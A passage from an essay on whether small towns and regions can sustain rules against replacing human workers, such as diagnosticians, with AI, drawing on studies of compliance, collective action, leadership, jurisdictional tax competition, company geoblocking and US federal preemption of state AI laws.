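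New York City has already had trouble enforcing a much simpler rule. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

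The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only to tools that replace human judgment or contribute heavily to it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, might have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. Nobody outside the firm can tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". A rule that let hospitals use software to "assist" doctors would create the same uncertainty, because each hospital would decide for itself where assistance ended.

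A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), suggests that the city could have found more violations. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied heavily on complaints but received only two about these tools in about two years. That is not very surprising, since rejected candidates seldom know whether a person or a program rejected them.

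New York has more than eight million residents and a larger budget than many countries, so it could have afforded a few specialists. Its experience is evidence that a large political unit can have the money to monitor AI and still fail to do so. It does not show that a small town would do better, since a town might have no official whose job included reading an audit of hiring software.

Employers may not know how much AI their staff use. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. More than half of the employees who used AI at work admitted hiding it or presenting its output as their own. People may admit this more readily in some countries than in others, and using a chatbot to write an email is much less serious than using one to read a scan. But the survey suggests that a hospital director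 could promise in good faith that her hospital will avoid diagnostic software while her staff use it without her knowledge.

For monitoring, the number of doctors therefore matters more than the number of hospitals. Ten hospitals are few enough for their directors to know one another, but the promise depends on what perhaps several hundred doctors do, each with a phone. If the directors cannot tell what their own doctors are doing, they lose the advantage that Olson saw in small groups, and ten hospitals may be no easier to monitor than a hundred, except that they require fewer visits.

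### Can a small place afford an inspector?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an inspection office needs at least three specialists, costs $600,000 a year, and can cover up to 60 hospitals. A state with 60 hospitals would pay $10,000 per hospital, a region with ten would pay $60,000, and a town with two would pay $300,000. The town could instead hire one part-time inspector, but she would need to understand both medicine and software and might have nobody to consult when a hospital's engineers disagreed with her.

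Poor monitoring also requires larger fines. If inspectors always found out, an annual fine of just over 1.5 million dollars would keep each of the ten hospitals from dismissing its diagnosticians. If inspectors had a one in four chance of catching a hospital each year, the fine would have to exceed 6 million. A small town may hesitate to impose a fine that could close one of its two hospitals, and the hospital's managers would know this.

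Small political units can reduce the cost. Several towns can share an inspector, although they must agree on who pays her. A town can also make firms pay for private auditors, as New York does, but someone still has to check that the firms hired them. Or it can rely on a larger government to inspect, as the groups in Wolong relied on the reserve. The town can then keep its own rule only as long as the larger government is willing to help.

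A town may do better with a rule that its residents can check without an expert. Requiring each hospital to employ at least four diagnosticians is much easier to enforce than requiring a doctor to study every scan. The town can compare the payroll with the number of people who come to work, and in a small town the nurses, patients and doctors' neighbours would soon notice if one of the four had left. The rule is cruder, since a hospital could keep its four doctors and give them little to do. It would still preserve some of the region's people who can tell when the software is wrong, provided they practise enough to keep their skills.

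Staff are probably the best informants about anything that happens on a screen. Wolong's managers offered households that reported illegal logging a cash reward and an exemption from the shared penalty. A region could reward hospital staff who report that doctors are approving scans without reading them, and waive the penalty for a hospital that reports its own violation. This would cost little in a political unit of any size, but it might work less well in a small town. If the town has two hospitals, a radiographer who reports one may have only the other left to work at, and everybody will probably guess who made the report.

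## Do differences between members and good leaders matter more than numbers?

So far, the ten hospitals have mostly had identical costs and benefits, as have the players in most of the experiments. Real groups usually contain a few members who have far more money than the rest or care far more about the outcome, and some members may want the opposite of what the others want. These differences can help a group or ruin it, and they change how its size affects its ability to resist pressure.

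### How a few members can pay for everyone

A critical mass is the smallest set of members whose contributions are enough to provide a public good. Oliver and Marwell calculated how it changes with group size, using the example of a computer centre whose users want a $125 software package that everyone could use. The average user is willing to give $5. If every user will give exactly $5, it takes 25 contributors to buy the package, whether the centre has 100 users or 10,000. If some will give more than others, a campaign that approaches the most generous first needs fewer people.

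The table shows Oliver and Marwell's results for two kinds of variation in how much users are willing to give. In the normal case, most users will give within about a dollar of the average, with as many above it as below. In the skewed case, most will give $5 or less, but a few will give far more. The last column shows how much the campaign must collect, as a share of all the money users are willing to give.

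| Users | Contributors needed if all give $5 | Normal case | Skewed case | Share of available money needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 | 0.25% |

A larger group needs fewer contributors because the package still costs $125 and the group has more people at every level of generosity. In the normal case, a group of 100 should contain one person who will give $8 and six who will give $7, so the campaign also has to approach people who will give only $6. A group of 10,000 should contain 60 people who will give $8 and two who will give $9. In the skewed case, the most generous person will give $12 in the group of 100 and $22 in the group of 10,000.

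Oliver and Marwell say both distributions have a standard deviation of $1, but the figures they print for the skewed case have a standard deviation of about $2.25. The skewed group therefore needs fewer contributors partly because its members differ more overall, not only because a few are exceptionally generous.

A group can also be too small. Twenty users with the same average would have only $100 between them, so they could not buy the package however well they organised. The larger group's advantage depends on jointness of supply, meaning that the cost stays at $125 as users are added.

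The few large contributors still have to find one another. Oliver and Marwell imagine a city in which five people would each give $1 million to a geology museum. If friendships formed at random, the five would probably never meet. But very rich people tend to know each other, and residents whose homes are in the path of a planned expressway are neighbours. Radiologists who oppose diagnostic software already share a professional association, but patients whose cancers the software missed may live hundreds of miles apart and have no reason to know of each other.

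Even if the potential contributors do meet, each may wait for the others to pay. In the normal case, 62 people in the group of 10,000 will give at least $8, but the campaign needs only 16 contributors. Oliver and Marwell avoid this problem by treating the amount each person will give as fixed.

Centola (2013) asks where the critical mass in critical mass theory comes from. People may join a campaign that is already succeeding, but somebody has to start it when it looks hopeless. Marwell and Oliver answer that when resources are unequal, a few people will have enough money and motivation to go first. But this requires the same people to have both.

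The theory also usually assumes that one member's resources can replace another's. Struben and Lee (2018) point out in *Collective Action, Networks, and Critical Mass for Market Formation* that this is often false. A rich donor can replace a thousand small donors in a campaign for a law on diagnostic software, but she cannot replace the six hospitals that must offer training places to keep a medical course open, unless she pays them to offer those places. Varied resources therefore help a campaign for a law more than they help a voluntary pact.

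### Differences in money, interests and identity

Group members can differ in several ways, with different effects. SESMAD's *Economic heterogeneity and collective action*, an entry in a database of theories about managing natural resources, argues that inequality of wealth may supply a critical mass if one person or a few would gain from the good even after paying its whole cost. This is Olson's privileged group again, and the condition isn't met if the rich don't care about the good.

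Opposed interests are more dangerous. If half the members of a group want human diagnosticians and the other half want cheaper scans, a larger pool of money lets both sides campaign harder. Organisation can't give them a common interest, although they might bargain. Social divisions such as language, religion or ethnicity can cause trouble even when everyone wants the same thing, because people may be less able or willing to hold members of another group to their promises.

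Farmers who share an irrigation canal often differ in all of these ways. A review in *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) of research on such farmers distinguishes several kinds of economic inequality alone, including inequality in wealth and in the sacrifices members make to cooperate. A large landowner might pay to repair the canal because most of the water reaches her fields, or let it decay because she has her own well. In one of the larger studies, Jeff Dayton-Johnson examined 54 irrigation societies in central Mexico. Canals were in worse condition where members owned more unequal amounts of land and where they were more socially divided.

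Those results don't support the hope that a rich member will usually step in. However, they come from comparing existing societies, and places with very unequal land may have other problems that make canals hard to maintain. Poteete and Ostrom's finding that institutions could compensate for differences among forest users suggests that the damage can be avoided.

Ruttan, in *Economic Heterogeneity and the Commons*, separates getting people to act together from providing a shared good, which helps explain why inequality can seem both helpful and harmful. If a landowner repairs the whole canal herself, the village has water but has hardly cooperated. The other farmers have gained no experience of working together, and they depend on her staying interested. A town whose richest resident pays for the campaign against diagnostic software would similarly depend on her not changing her mind.

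### Why ethnic divisions weakened cooperation in Kampala

The commenter on LessWrong expected a small group of founders to resist AI partly because they would share a culture. Experiments in Uganda help show what a shared identity contributes. In a poor and ethnically mixed part of Kampala, residents depended largely on voluntary contributions for rubbish collection, drainage and security. Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues had found that more diverse neighbourhoods there organised less of this work. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (2007), they recruited a random sample of 300 people from the area and tested possible reasons separately.

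| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members of an ethnic group want the same public goods | A survey about drains, rubbish and security | No clear difference between groups |
| People are more generous to their own group | Dividing 1,000 shillings anonymously with two others | No clear difference |
| People work better with their own group | Solving a puzzle in pairs | 48% of same-group pairs and 38% of mixed pairs succeeded, which could be chance |
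| People can find members of their own group more easily | Searching for a stranger | 43% found a target from their own group and 28% found one from another |
| People cooperate more readily with their own group | A two-person game in which players saw each other's pictures | Players were 18 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their own group |

In the search, the researchers gave 148 participants a stranger's photograph, name and parish, and offered them up to 20,000 shillings, more than half the average monthly income, to find the person quickly. Someone who is easy to find is also easy to confront about a broken promise. The evidence for this difference is only moderately strong because there were so few searches.

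In the two-person public goods game, each player could either keep a 1,000-shilling note or put it into a joint project that paid both players 750 shillings each. Overall, players cooperated 56% of the time. The effect of shared ethnicity came mainly from people who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game, so shared ethnicity seems to have restrained the people most likely to free ride.

Habyarimana and colleagues then added a third player who watched the other two and could pay 500 shillings to wipe out a player's earnings. Cooperation rose to 62%, and players now cooperated about equally whether or not their partner shared their ethnicity. The researchers had expected the threat of punishment to work better within ethnic groups, and punishers who had been generous in the earlier game did punish more often within them. They took 58% of their chances to punish a defector when all three players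 shared an ethnicity, compared with 35% in other groups of three.

This suggests that an outside enforcer can replace some of what a shared identity provides. A mixed city with a trusted inspector might keep a rule on AI as well as a village where everyone belongs to the same church does. The researchers similarly recommend policies that encourage repeated contact and a free flow of information between ethnic groups instead of segregation.

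The experiments are weaker evidence about the commenter's founders, who would share a belief in the value of human work. Members of the same ethnic group in Kampala did not especially agree about drains or rubbish. People who join a group because of a belief might cooperate out of conviction, even if they don't expect anyone to punish them for refusing.

### Do good leaders make groups succeed?

Some groups with unpromising members succeed because of their leader. *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo, 2011) compared 130 fisheries around the world in which fishers shared management with the authorities, and related the features of each fishery to its social, economic and ecological success. Strong leadership was the most important feature, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas.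 Enforcement mattered less. The most successful fisheries had at least eight of the features studied, so even a very good leader seldom achieved much alone.

One objection is that success may produce good leaders. A capable person might prefer to run a fishery that is already doing well, and fishers may keep a leader while catches are high and replace her when catches fall. People may also credit the leader of a thriving fishery with strengths they would not have mentioned if the fish had disappeared.

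Kosfeld and Rustagi (2015), in *Leader Punishment and Cooperation in Groups*, dealt with the last of these problems by observing leaders directly. Members of groups that manage shared forests in Ethiopia played a game in which they could cooperate or free ride, and their real leader could punish them. The leaders all faced the same situation but punished very differently. Groups whose leaders punished in ways that favoured equality and efficiency had healthier forests, while groups whose leaders punished indiscriminately had relatively poor ones.

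A leader's reputation could not have distorted this measure, because the game was the same for everyone. But Kosfeld and Rustagi did not choose who led each group. Villagers who already cared about their forest might have picked a fair-minded leader, and a leader whose group constantly broke the rules might have become harsh.

Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, used random assignment to avoid this difficulty. They held meetings with 580 participants in 52 rural Bolivian communities, which averaged 27 households. Participants earned up to 45 bolivianos, about a day's farm wage, and could give some of it to buy environmental books for the local school, which cost 10 bolivianos each. In some sessions, everyone gave privately. In others, either the community's elected president or a randomly chosen resident gave publicly first, and then the rest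 gave privately.

When the president went first, sessions of about five or six people raised 9.4 bolivianos more than private sessions, which raised about 43. The increase was enough for nearly one extra book, but the estimate is uncertain and only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. When a randomly chosen resident went first, the total did not rise.

Much of the increase came from what the presidents themselves gave. They gave 14.3 bolivianos on average when they went first, while people in the private sessions, who saw nobody give, averaged 7.8. People who watched a president give also averaged 7.8, but their giving depended on the president's example. Compared with people in the private sessions, they were about 15 percentage points more likely to give at least 10 bolivianos when the president had done so, and about 18 points less likely when the president had given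 less, so a leader who sets a poor example may do more harm than one who sets none.

Since chance decided whether the president gave first, the higher total can't be due to generous communities having better presidents. But Jack and Recalde did not randomize who became president or how much each president gave. Their experiment is good evidence that an elected leader's public example can matter, but it doesn't settle whether replacing a bad leader with a good one would rescue a failing group. They also didn't ask anyone to give up more than part of a day's wage.

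For the ten hospitals, the result suggests that a respected director should announce, before the others decide, that her hospital will keep its diagnosticians. Announcing that she was keeping one doctor out of eight would be a mistake, because the others might take that as the standard.

Small societies will vary in whether they have leaders who can resist AI, but being small doesn't make a society much more likely to have one. If one in ten people who might hold office is willing and able to lead a refusal of AI, about 100 of 1,000 self-governing towns will have such a leader at any time, while a country with a single national leader has a 10% chance of having one. A town that depends on one exceptional mayor may lose its rule against AI when she retires.

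### A town where a few people gain from AI

Suppose a town has 3,000 voters and three large employers: a hospital, a food-packing plant and an insurance office. The employers plan to replace 600 workers with AI. The employers would gain $4 million a year each, or $12 million in total, while the workers would lose $30,000 a year each, or $18 million. So the town as a whole would be better off with a rule against the replacement.

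A campaign for the rule would cost $60,000, mostly for a lawyer, leaflets and an organiser. If the workers are willing to give an average of $50 each, they can raise only $30,000, even if nobody free rides. The employers could match the full $60,000 with half a percent of one year's gain. If money decides the matter, the employers win, because the workers, though numerous and with more at stake in total, have little to spend before they lose their jobs and less afterwards.

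The workers have the advantage in a vote. If each of the 600 workers has two relatives or friends who vote the same way, 1,800 of the 3,000 voters, or 60%, support the rule. But the outcome also depends on who controls the agenda. Suppose a council of five decides which proposals reach the voters, and three of its members work for the employers or rent property to them. If the council never puts the rule to a vote, the majority can't pass it.

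Now suppose the same town, with the same population and inequality, has a charter that requires a referendum if 5% of voters sign a petition. The workers need only 150 signatures, which they can collect among themselves in an afternoon. They may then win even if the employers spend heavily on advertising, because many voters know somebody who would lose a job.

Inequality could also save the rule. If a retired surgeon who owns much of the land around the town were willing to give $100,000 to stop the replacement, she could pay for the campaign herself, making her a critical mass of one. But if she hoped to sell her land to a company that wants the town to welcome AI, her fortune would become an obstacle. We can therefore predict little from a town's inequality without knowing what its richest residents want.

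The three employers may also have influence that does not depend on spending. In Jack and Recalde's experiment, randomly chosen residents who resembled the presidents, for instance in education and wealth, influenced others about as much as the presidents did. In this town, the employers' example could be the most influential. If the hospital's owner tells a public meeting that AI is unavoidable, some voters who have no job at risk may believe her.

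The employers could offer to pay the workers for their consent. With a gain of $12 million, they could not cover the workers' loss of $18 million. If their gain were $24 million, they could pay every worker the full $30,000 and still keep $6 million. The workers might reasonably accept, but they would need a way to enforce the payments in later years, when they no longer had a workplace to organise in. The payments would also not help patients who wanted a human to check their scans.

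Winning the vote would not end the contest, because the council would still appoint the inspectors. Local control does not guarantee that ordinary residents are in charge. Cinner (2012) notes that sharing the management of fisheries with communities can worsen social inequalities. The council could appoint one part-time inspector and send her to the smallest businesses.

A larger political unit might help the workers raise the money they lack. If 100 similar towns belonged to one state, their 60,000 threatened workers could give $3 million at $50 each. If a statewide campaign cost ten times as much as the town's, it would need $600,000, a fifth of what they could give. The employers would also have a hundred times as much money, but they already had enough to win in a single town, so the merger would help the workers more.

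### Are small places more alike?

If towns were random samples of the national population, two people picked at random from a small town would be just as likely to differ in wealth, religion or opinion as two people picked at random from the country. People often assume that a small town has fewer disagreements than a country, but in this sense it would not.

A small town, however, would be more likely to lack people of any rare kind. It might have nobody rich and committed enough to fund a campaign for a rule on AI, and no rich opponent of the rule either. This makes it harder to predict whether the town will be better or worse at refusing AI.

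People move to be near others like themselves, and neighbours often work in the same trade, so towns are not random samples. The Bolivian communities were small and fairly similar to one another in culture and wealth. But Jack and Recalde describe the whole region that way, about 7,400 square kilometres, so the similarity did not come from dividing it into villages. Habyarimana and colleagues studied only four adjacent parishes in Kampala, yet their survey compared the area's ten largest ethnic groups. They chose the area because it was diverse, so it shows only that a small place can be very mixed.

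Conflict over AI can also be sharper when workers have similar jobs. In a town with one big employer, the workers may be nearly unanimous, but the owner can reward or punish a large share of the voters. In a big city, the same owner employs a tiny fraction of the electorate. The workers there have less in common and may find it harder to organise, but they can more easily find another job if they speak out.

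Dividing a country into towns can still create places where most people agree, if like-minded people live near one another. Suppose 40% of a country's voters want to keep human diagnosticians, with 60% support in half its towns and 20% in the other half. A national referendum to keep them would fail, but local ones would pass in half the towns. This advantage depends on where the borders run, because if supporters made up 40% of every town, the local votes would fail too.

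The commenter's founders would be alike for a stronger reason, since only people who wanted a society built on human work would choose to leave and join them. Their agreement could be very strong at first, and it would come more from this self-selection than from the group's small size. Their children, who would not have chosen to leave, might disagree with them and with each other.

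## Can a small political unit keep its rule against outside competition?

A town could vote unanimously to keep its human diagnosticians, hire an honest inspector and still lose them, because the hospital across the border isn't bound by the town's rule. Jurisdictional competition is rivalry between political units for firms, workers and investment, and it can push each of them to loosen its rules. Economists have studied it mainly through taxes, and their standard models predict that small places will undercut their larger neighbours.

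### Why a small place gains more by undercutting

Suppose a town with 1,000 jobs lies next to a city with 100,000, and both require firms to keep people in certain roles. If the town loosens its rule and 500 jobs move there from the city, employment in the town grows by 50%. If the city loosens its rule instead, it can gain at most the town's 1,000 jobs, an increase of 1%.

Loosening the rule also eliminates some jobs, because firms that are already there will replace some of their staff. If a tenth of existing jobs disappear, the town loses 100 and gains 500, while the city loses 10,000 and gains no more than 1,000. This gives the town good reason to drop its rule and the city good reason to keep it. The town also risks more by keeping its rule. If a third place with no rule attracted 500 jobs, the town could lose half its employment, while the city would lose at most 0.5%.

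Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, model this kind of rivalry between two countries. Each shopper buys one item, at home or across the border, and each government sets the tax that raises the most revenue given the other's tax. Let δ be the cost of travelling from the far end of a country to the border, and θ the small country's population as a fraction of the large one's. The large country charges δ(2 + θ)/3 and the small one δ(1 + 2θ)/3, so the small country charges less unless the two populations are equal.

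The table applies these formulas with a travel cost of $10. In every row but the first, one country has a tenth of the other's population.

| | Large country's tax | Small country's tax | Large country's revenue per resident | Small country's revenue per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal populations | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Unequal, free to choose | $7 | $4 | $4.90 | $16 |
| Unequal, same tax of $5.50 in both | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
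| Unequal, minimum tax of $5 | $7.50 | $5 | $5.63 | $17.50 |

In the second row, 30% of the large country's shoppers cross the border, so the small country has four customers for every resident. It would lose most of its revenue if both countries had to charge $5.50. Kanbur and Keen find that the small country loses from any common rate between the rates the two countries would choose for themselves, but that both gain from a minimum tax in that range. The small country gains because its neighbour responds to the minimum by raising its own tax, so the small country is still cheaper.

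If rules on AI work the same way, a town might oppose a uniform rule for its whole region but accept a minimum standard. For example, the region could require at least one diagnostician for every 20,000 residents and let the town require more.

Sam Bucovetsky reached a similar result in 1991 for regions that tax investment. In a simple version of his model, a region attracts capital by setting its tax below the average for all regions. But when a large region cuts its tax, it also lowers the average, which cancels much of the advantage. The capital a region attracts per resident with a given tax cut is proportional to 1 − s, where s is its share of the total population. A region with a tenth of the population therefore attracts nine times as much per resident as a region with the other nine-tenths.

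### Do small places set lower taxes in practice?

Small political units sometimes keep their rules against outside competition. *The Effect of Agglomeration Size on Local Taxes* used data on Swiss municipalities from 1985 to 2005 and found that, within an urban area, larger municipalities set higher taxes. Studies of municipalities in the Netherlands and in the German state of Baden-Württemberg found the same pattern, but studies of Sweden and the province of Milan found the opposite.

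*Sensitivity versus size* (Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan, 2025) reports that when a US county sets a higher local tax than all its neighbours, it is also the most populous of them in only 16% of cases. For a county with five neighbours, chance alone would produce about 17%, so population seems to explain very little about which county sets the highest tax.

They argue that the usual prediction depends on there being only two competitors. In that case, every shopper one place loses goes to the other, so a tax change moves the same number of people whichever place makes it. That number is a larger fraction of the smaller place's customers. With three places, where people live also matters. Massachusetts has densely populated borders with both Connecticut and Rhode Island, while the border between those two states is mostly farmland. A tax cut in Massachusetts would therefore attract more shoppers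 than one in either neighbour, and Massachusetts might gain the most from undercutting even though it is the largest.

By this reasoning, a town in a remote valley may find it easier to keep its rule than a city with suburbs in three states. Small places may also have fewer rivals. In a survey of 714 mayors in Baden-Württemberg, mayors of smaller municipalities tended to see their strongest competitors within the state, while mayors of larger ones also saw competitors in other states or countries.

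A small place that undercuts its larger neighbor may not win customers either. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, shows that if prices before tax differ between countries, shoppers from the small country may buy in the large one. Similarly, a city's hospitals might already charge less than a town's because they treat more patients. Even if the town allowed diagnostic software, its residents might still drive to the city.

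Tax havens are the best-known example of small places that profit from undercutting others. According to *Dictators Don't Compete*, tax havens' average GDP per head is twice that of other countries. But the paper treats size as only part of the reason some countries compete for foreign capital and others do not, and many small countries have never become havens. The evidence suggests that being small gives a place a motive to undercut, but geography and politics can easily outweigh it.

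### Where rules on AI differ from taxes

Governments could be more tempted to undercut each other on AI rules than on taxes, because the loss is less visible. A government that cuts a tax immediately collects less from everyone who was already paying it. But a town that lets its hospitals dismiss their diagnosticians may not miss their skills until the software makes a serious mistake.

On the other hand, a place that competes by letting firms replace workers will tend to attract firms with few workers. In the example of the town and the city, the firms that move might need only 50 people to do what 500 did before. The town would then gain 50 jobs and lose 100 of its own. It might still want the firms for the taxes they pay, but it could no longer justify the change as a way to create jobs.

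A rule can also apply wherever the customer is, whereas shoppers in Kanbur and Keen's model pay the tax of the country where they buy. A county could require a doctor to read every scan taken in the county, including scans that a hospital sends to a company 2,000 miles away. The company would gain nothing by moving to a place with looser rules. Patients could still travel to another county for a scan, but few people will drive four hours to save a little money.

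A local rule protecting human work can withstand outside competition only for services that people use locally. In the town where three employers planned to replace 600 workers, a rule protecting the insurance office's clerks would raise the office's costs but not those of rivals elsewhere. If most of the office's customers live outside the town, those rivals could take them without operating there. The same is true of the food-packing plant. A small political unit could therefore protect human work more easily in hospitals, schools and courts than in industries that sell to outsiders.

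Small places usually sell a larger share of what they produce to outsiders than large ones do. A country of 300 million can have insurers, food packers and software firms that mostly serve one another's workers. A town of 5,000 may have one large employer with almost no local customers. If both adopt the same rule, a larger share of the town's economy will face competitors that don't have to follow it.

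### When will a software company adapt its product?

A county may want to use AI on its own terms instead of refusing it. Suppose it allows diagnostic software only if the software records how long a doctor looked at each scan. If the vendor would earn $10 a year per resident and this feature would cost $5 million a year, the vendor will add it only for a market of more than 500,000 people. A county of 50,000 would bring in $500,000 a year, so the vendor would do better to stop selling there.

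The county's chances improve if a larger place has already made the same demand. Once the company has built the feature for a state of ten million, switching it on for one more county may cost very little. Ten counties of 50,000 could also reach the threshold together, but only if they adopted the same requirement. If each wrote its own version, the company might face ten separate costs and leave all ten.

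The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies accept the European Union's strict rules because they don't want to lose customers in a market of about 450 million people. She says they often apply those rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two, and she calls this the Brussels effect. The effect depends on the EU's population and on its officials' ability to write and enforce detailed rules. It is weaker when a company can easily make a separate version for each place.

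Recent cases suggest that AI companies can often restrict their products in a single jurisdiction to comply with its rules. Minnesota, which has about six million residents, banned AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people. Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* reports a fine of $500,000 for each violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, complaining that it would have "no practical choice but to restrict" the image editor of its chatbot, Grok. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI then said it had disabled the banned capability for users in the state.

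Minnesota therefore changed the product within its borders without requiring xAI to change it everywhere. The company had already chosen this approach. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it’s illegal* reports that in January 2026 xAI said it would block content in places where it was illegal. Blocking by location helps a small political unit that wants a rule for itself, because the company has less reason to fight a rule that affects few customers, but it limits the unit's influence on how AI develops elsewhere.

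Amazon withheld a face recognition feature from an even smaller place, Portland, Oregon, which has fewer than 700,000 residents. The feature, called Familiar Faces, lets Ring doorbell cameras identify visitors. EFF, an American digital rights group, notes that Amazon said it would not offer the feature in Portland, Illinois or Texas. Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring’s new facial recognition feature* adds that Portland restricts private companies' use of face recognition, and that courts had already found large technology companies liable under the Illinois and Texas laws.

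Texas has more than 30 million residents, yet Amazon treated it much as it treated Portland, so a large market evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will build a compliant version. Amazon's expected legal costs may have grown with the number of Texans who used the feature. If so, having more customers would not have made compliance more worthwhile. The example uses a fixed cost of $5 million, so it understates how difficult a large market can be to serve.

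Small political units may find it easier to refuse an AI product than to get a better one. A company's withdrawal is a success for a unit that wanted to keep the product out. Portland's restrictions kept out a face recognition feature, and a town that wants no diagnostic software would be equally happy if the company refused to sell there. Small size is a much greater disadvantage for a town that wants software with a particular safeguard, because it needs the company to spend money adding it.

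Even a refusal can fail if doctors secretly use software that a company doesn't officially offer in the county. The company may be less interested in helping to stop them than Amazon or xAI were when they faced legal penalties.

### Smaller units have more neighbours to persuade

A town that can't withstand competition might ask its rivals to adopt the same rule, but smaller political units mean more rivals to persuade. Eight billion people could form 800 units of 10 million or 160,000 units of 50,000. Agreement within each unit might be easier in the second case, but a worldwide pact would need 200 times as many signatures.

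Olson's argument about individuals then applies to the units themselves. One of 160,000 units would get a much smaller share of a pact's benefits than one of 800, so it would have less reason to pay for negotiations or monitoring. If each unit independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would be about 45% among 800 units and practically zero among 160,000.

The calculation exaggerates the difficulty because towns in the same country are not independent of one another. They could also let national governments negotiate for them, which would reduce the number of parties to about 200. But those governments would then need the authority to make the towns keep the agreement, so the towns would give up some of the autonomy that made them small political units.

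The number of units that must agree also depends on the rule. A county that wants doctors to read the scans taken there may need an agreement only with the few counties within driving distance. An insurance town would need one with every place from which a rival could sell policies. A pact to slow development of the most advanced AI would need the places that could develop it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former minister of digital affairs, told Computer Weekly that "only a handful of nations" can compete for dominance. If those nations broke up into towns, more governments would have to agree, unless the towns were too poor to develop such systems alone.

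### What small places have in their favour

Outside competition may make a small society more cohesive. In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), the political scientist Peter Katzenstein studied small European countries, including Austria, Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands. These countries depended heavily on foreign trade and were too small to set its terms. He argued that this vulnerability encouraged employers, unions and governments to bargain continuously and see themselves as partners, while their counterparts in larger countries could fight one another with less risk.

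His account supports the idea that small countries can agree on how to respond to AI more than the idea that they will refuse it. The countries he studied mostly kept their markets open, let their industries change and used public money to help people who lost out. Such a country might quickly adopt cheap diagnostic software and pay to retrain its diagnosticians. The retraining would help them, but the country would still lose its supply of people who can tell when the software is wrong.

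Even the smallest of these countries also had several million residents, a national budget and its own trade policy. A town has no national budget or trade policy and may have only one employer to bargain with. If that employer can leave and the workers can't, a shared sense of vulnerability might make them accept whatever it proposes.

Small places could instead specialise in services provided by people rather than AI. Suppose ten million people live within reach of a town of 50,000, and 2% of them would pay extra to have a doctor read their scans. Those 200,000 customers, four for every resident of the town, could keep its hospitals busy without any rule. A state with ten million residents could not support most of its hospitals on the same 2%. A small place can therefore prosper by attracting a minority of its neighbours' customers with a stricter standard, much as a tax haven attracts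 them with lower taxes.

But nothing reserves these customers for the town. A hospital in the city could employ a few doctors for patients who ask for them and use software for everybody else. The town would need a reputation that the city's hospital couldn't easily copy, perhaps because the town's doctors all stay in practice by reading hundreds of ordinary scans a week. It would also have to convince patients that its doctors really read the scans. If the doctors turned out to make more mistakes than the software, many of the 2% would probably change their minds.

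A small place would be under less pressure if its largest rivals agreed to compete less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that they may well do so, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and trustworthy AI could warn leaders of the danger and help them make deals. It also compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can last because each player can respond if another breaks the agreement.

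In an invented example, two powers each gain 3 a year while both hold back. If one breaks the agreement, it gains 5 that year and 1 a year afterwards, because the other stops holding back. Over two years it would gain 6 either way, but over ten years it would gain 30 by keeping the agreement and 14 by breaking it. If a year's lead in AI were enough to make the other power's response irrelevant, however, the game would no longer repeat, and the agreement could collapse at once.

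*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also sets out how coordination could fail. There might be about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, with hundreds of senior people involved in the decisions. One country's AI might be unable to verify another's promises without inspecting its training data and code, and the other country would refuse for fear of giving away secrets. In the discussion below the piece, Kulveit objects that a few dozen people don't really control a large state or company. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution.

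The optimistic case is stronger for preventing a catastrophe that would hurt the leaders than for protecting ordinary jobs. The American and Chinese governments might agree not to give AI control of their armies and still let their companies sell diagnostic software everywhere. A small town would then be safer, but its hospitals would face the same competition. The argument also relies on there being only a few powers, so it is a reason to want few political units at the top, whatever the size of the others.

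### When a higher government overrides the rule

A town whose rule survives competition from its neighbours can still lose it to preemption, in which a higher government's law or order displaces the rules of a lower one. In the United States, the federal government has been trying to preempt state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans in Congress were making another attempt, and President Trump signed an executive order on the subject the following month.

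As of 29 November 2026, none of the main federal efforts had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

| Date | Federal action | Form |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and makes states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | Executive order |
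| March 2026 | Asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | White House recommendations to Congress |
| July 2026 | Argues that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency |
| November 2026 | Would bar some new state obligations on AI developers, though a sponsor wants to let stricter state laws stand | Bill in the House of Representatives |

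The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. No court had ruled on the task force's or the commission's theory by then. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that, six months after the order, states were regulating AI increasingly often.

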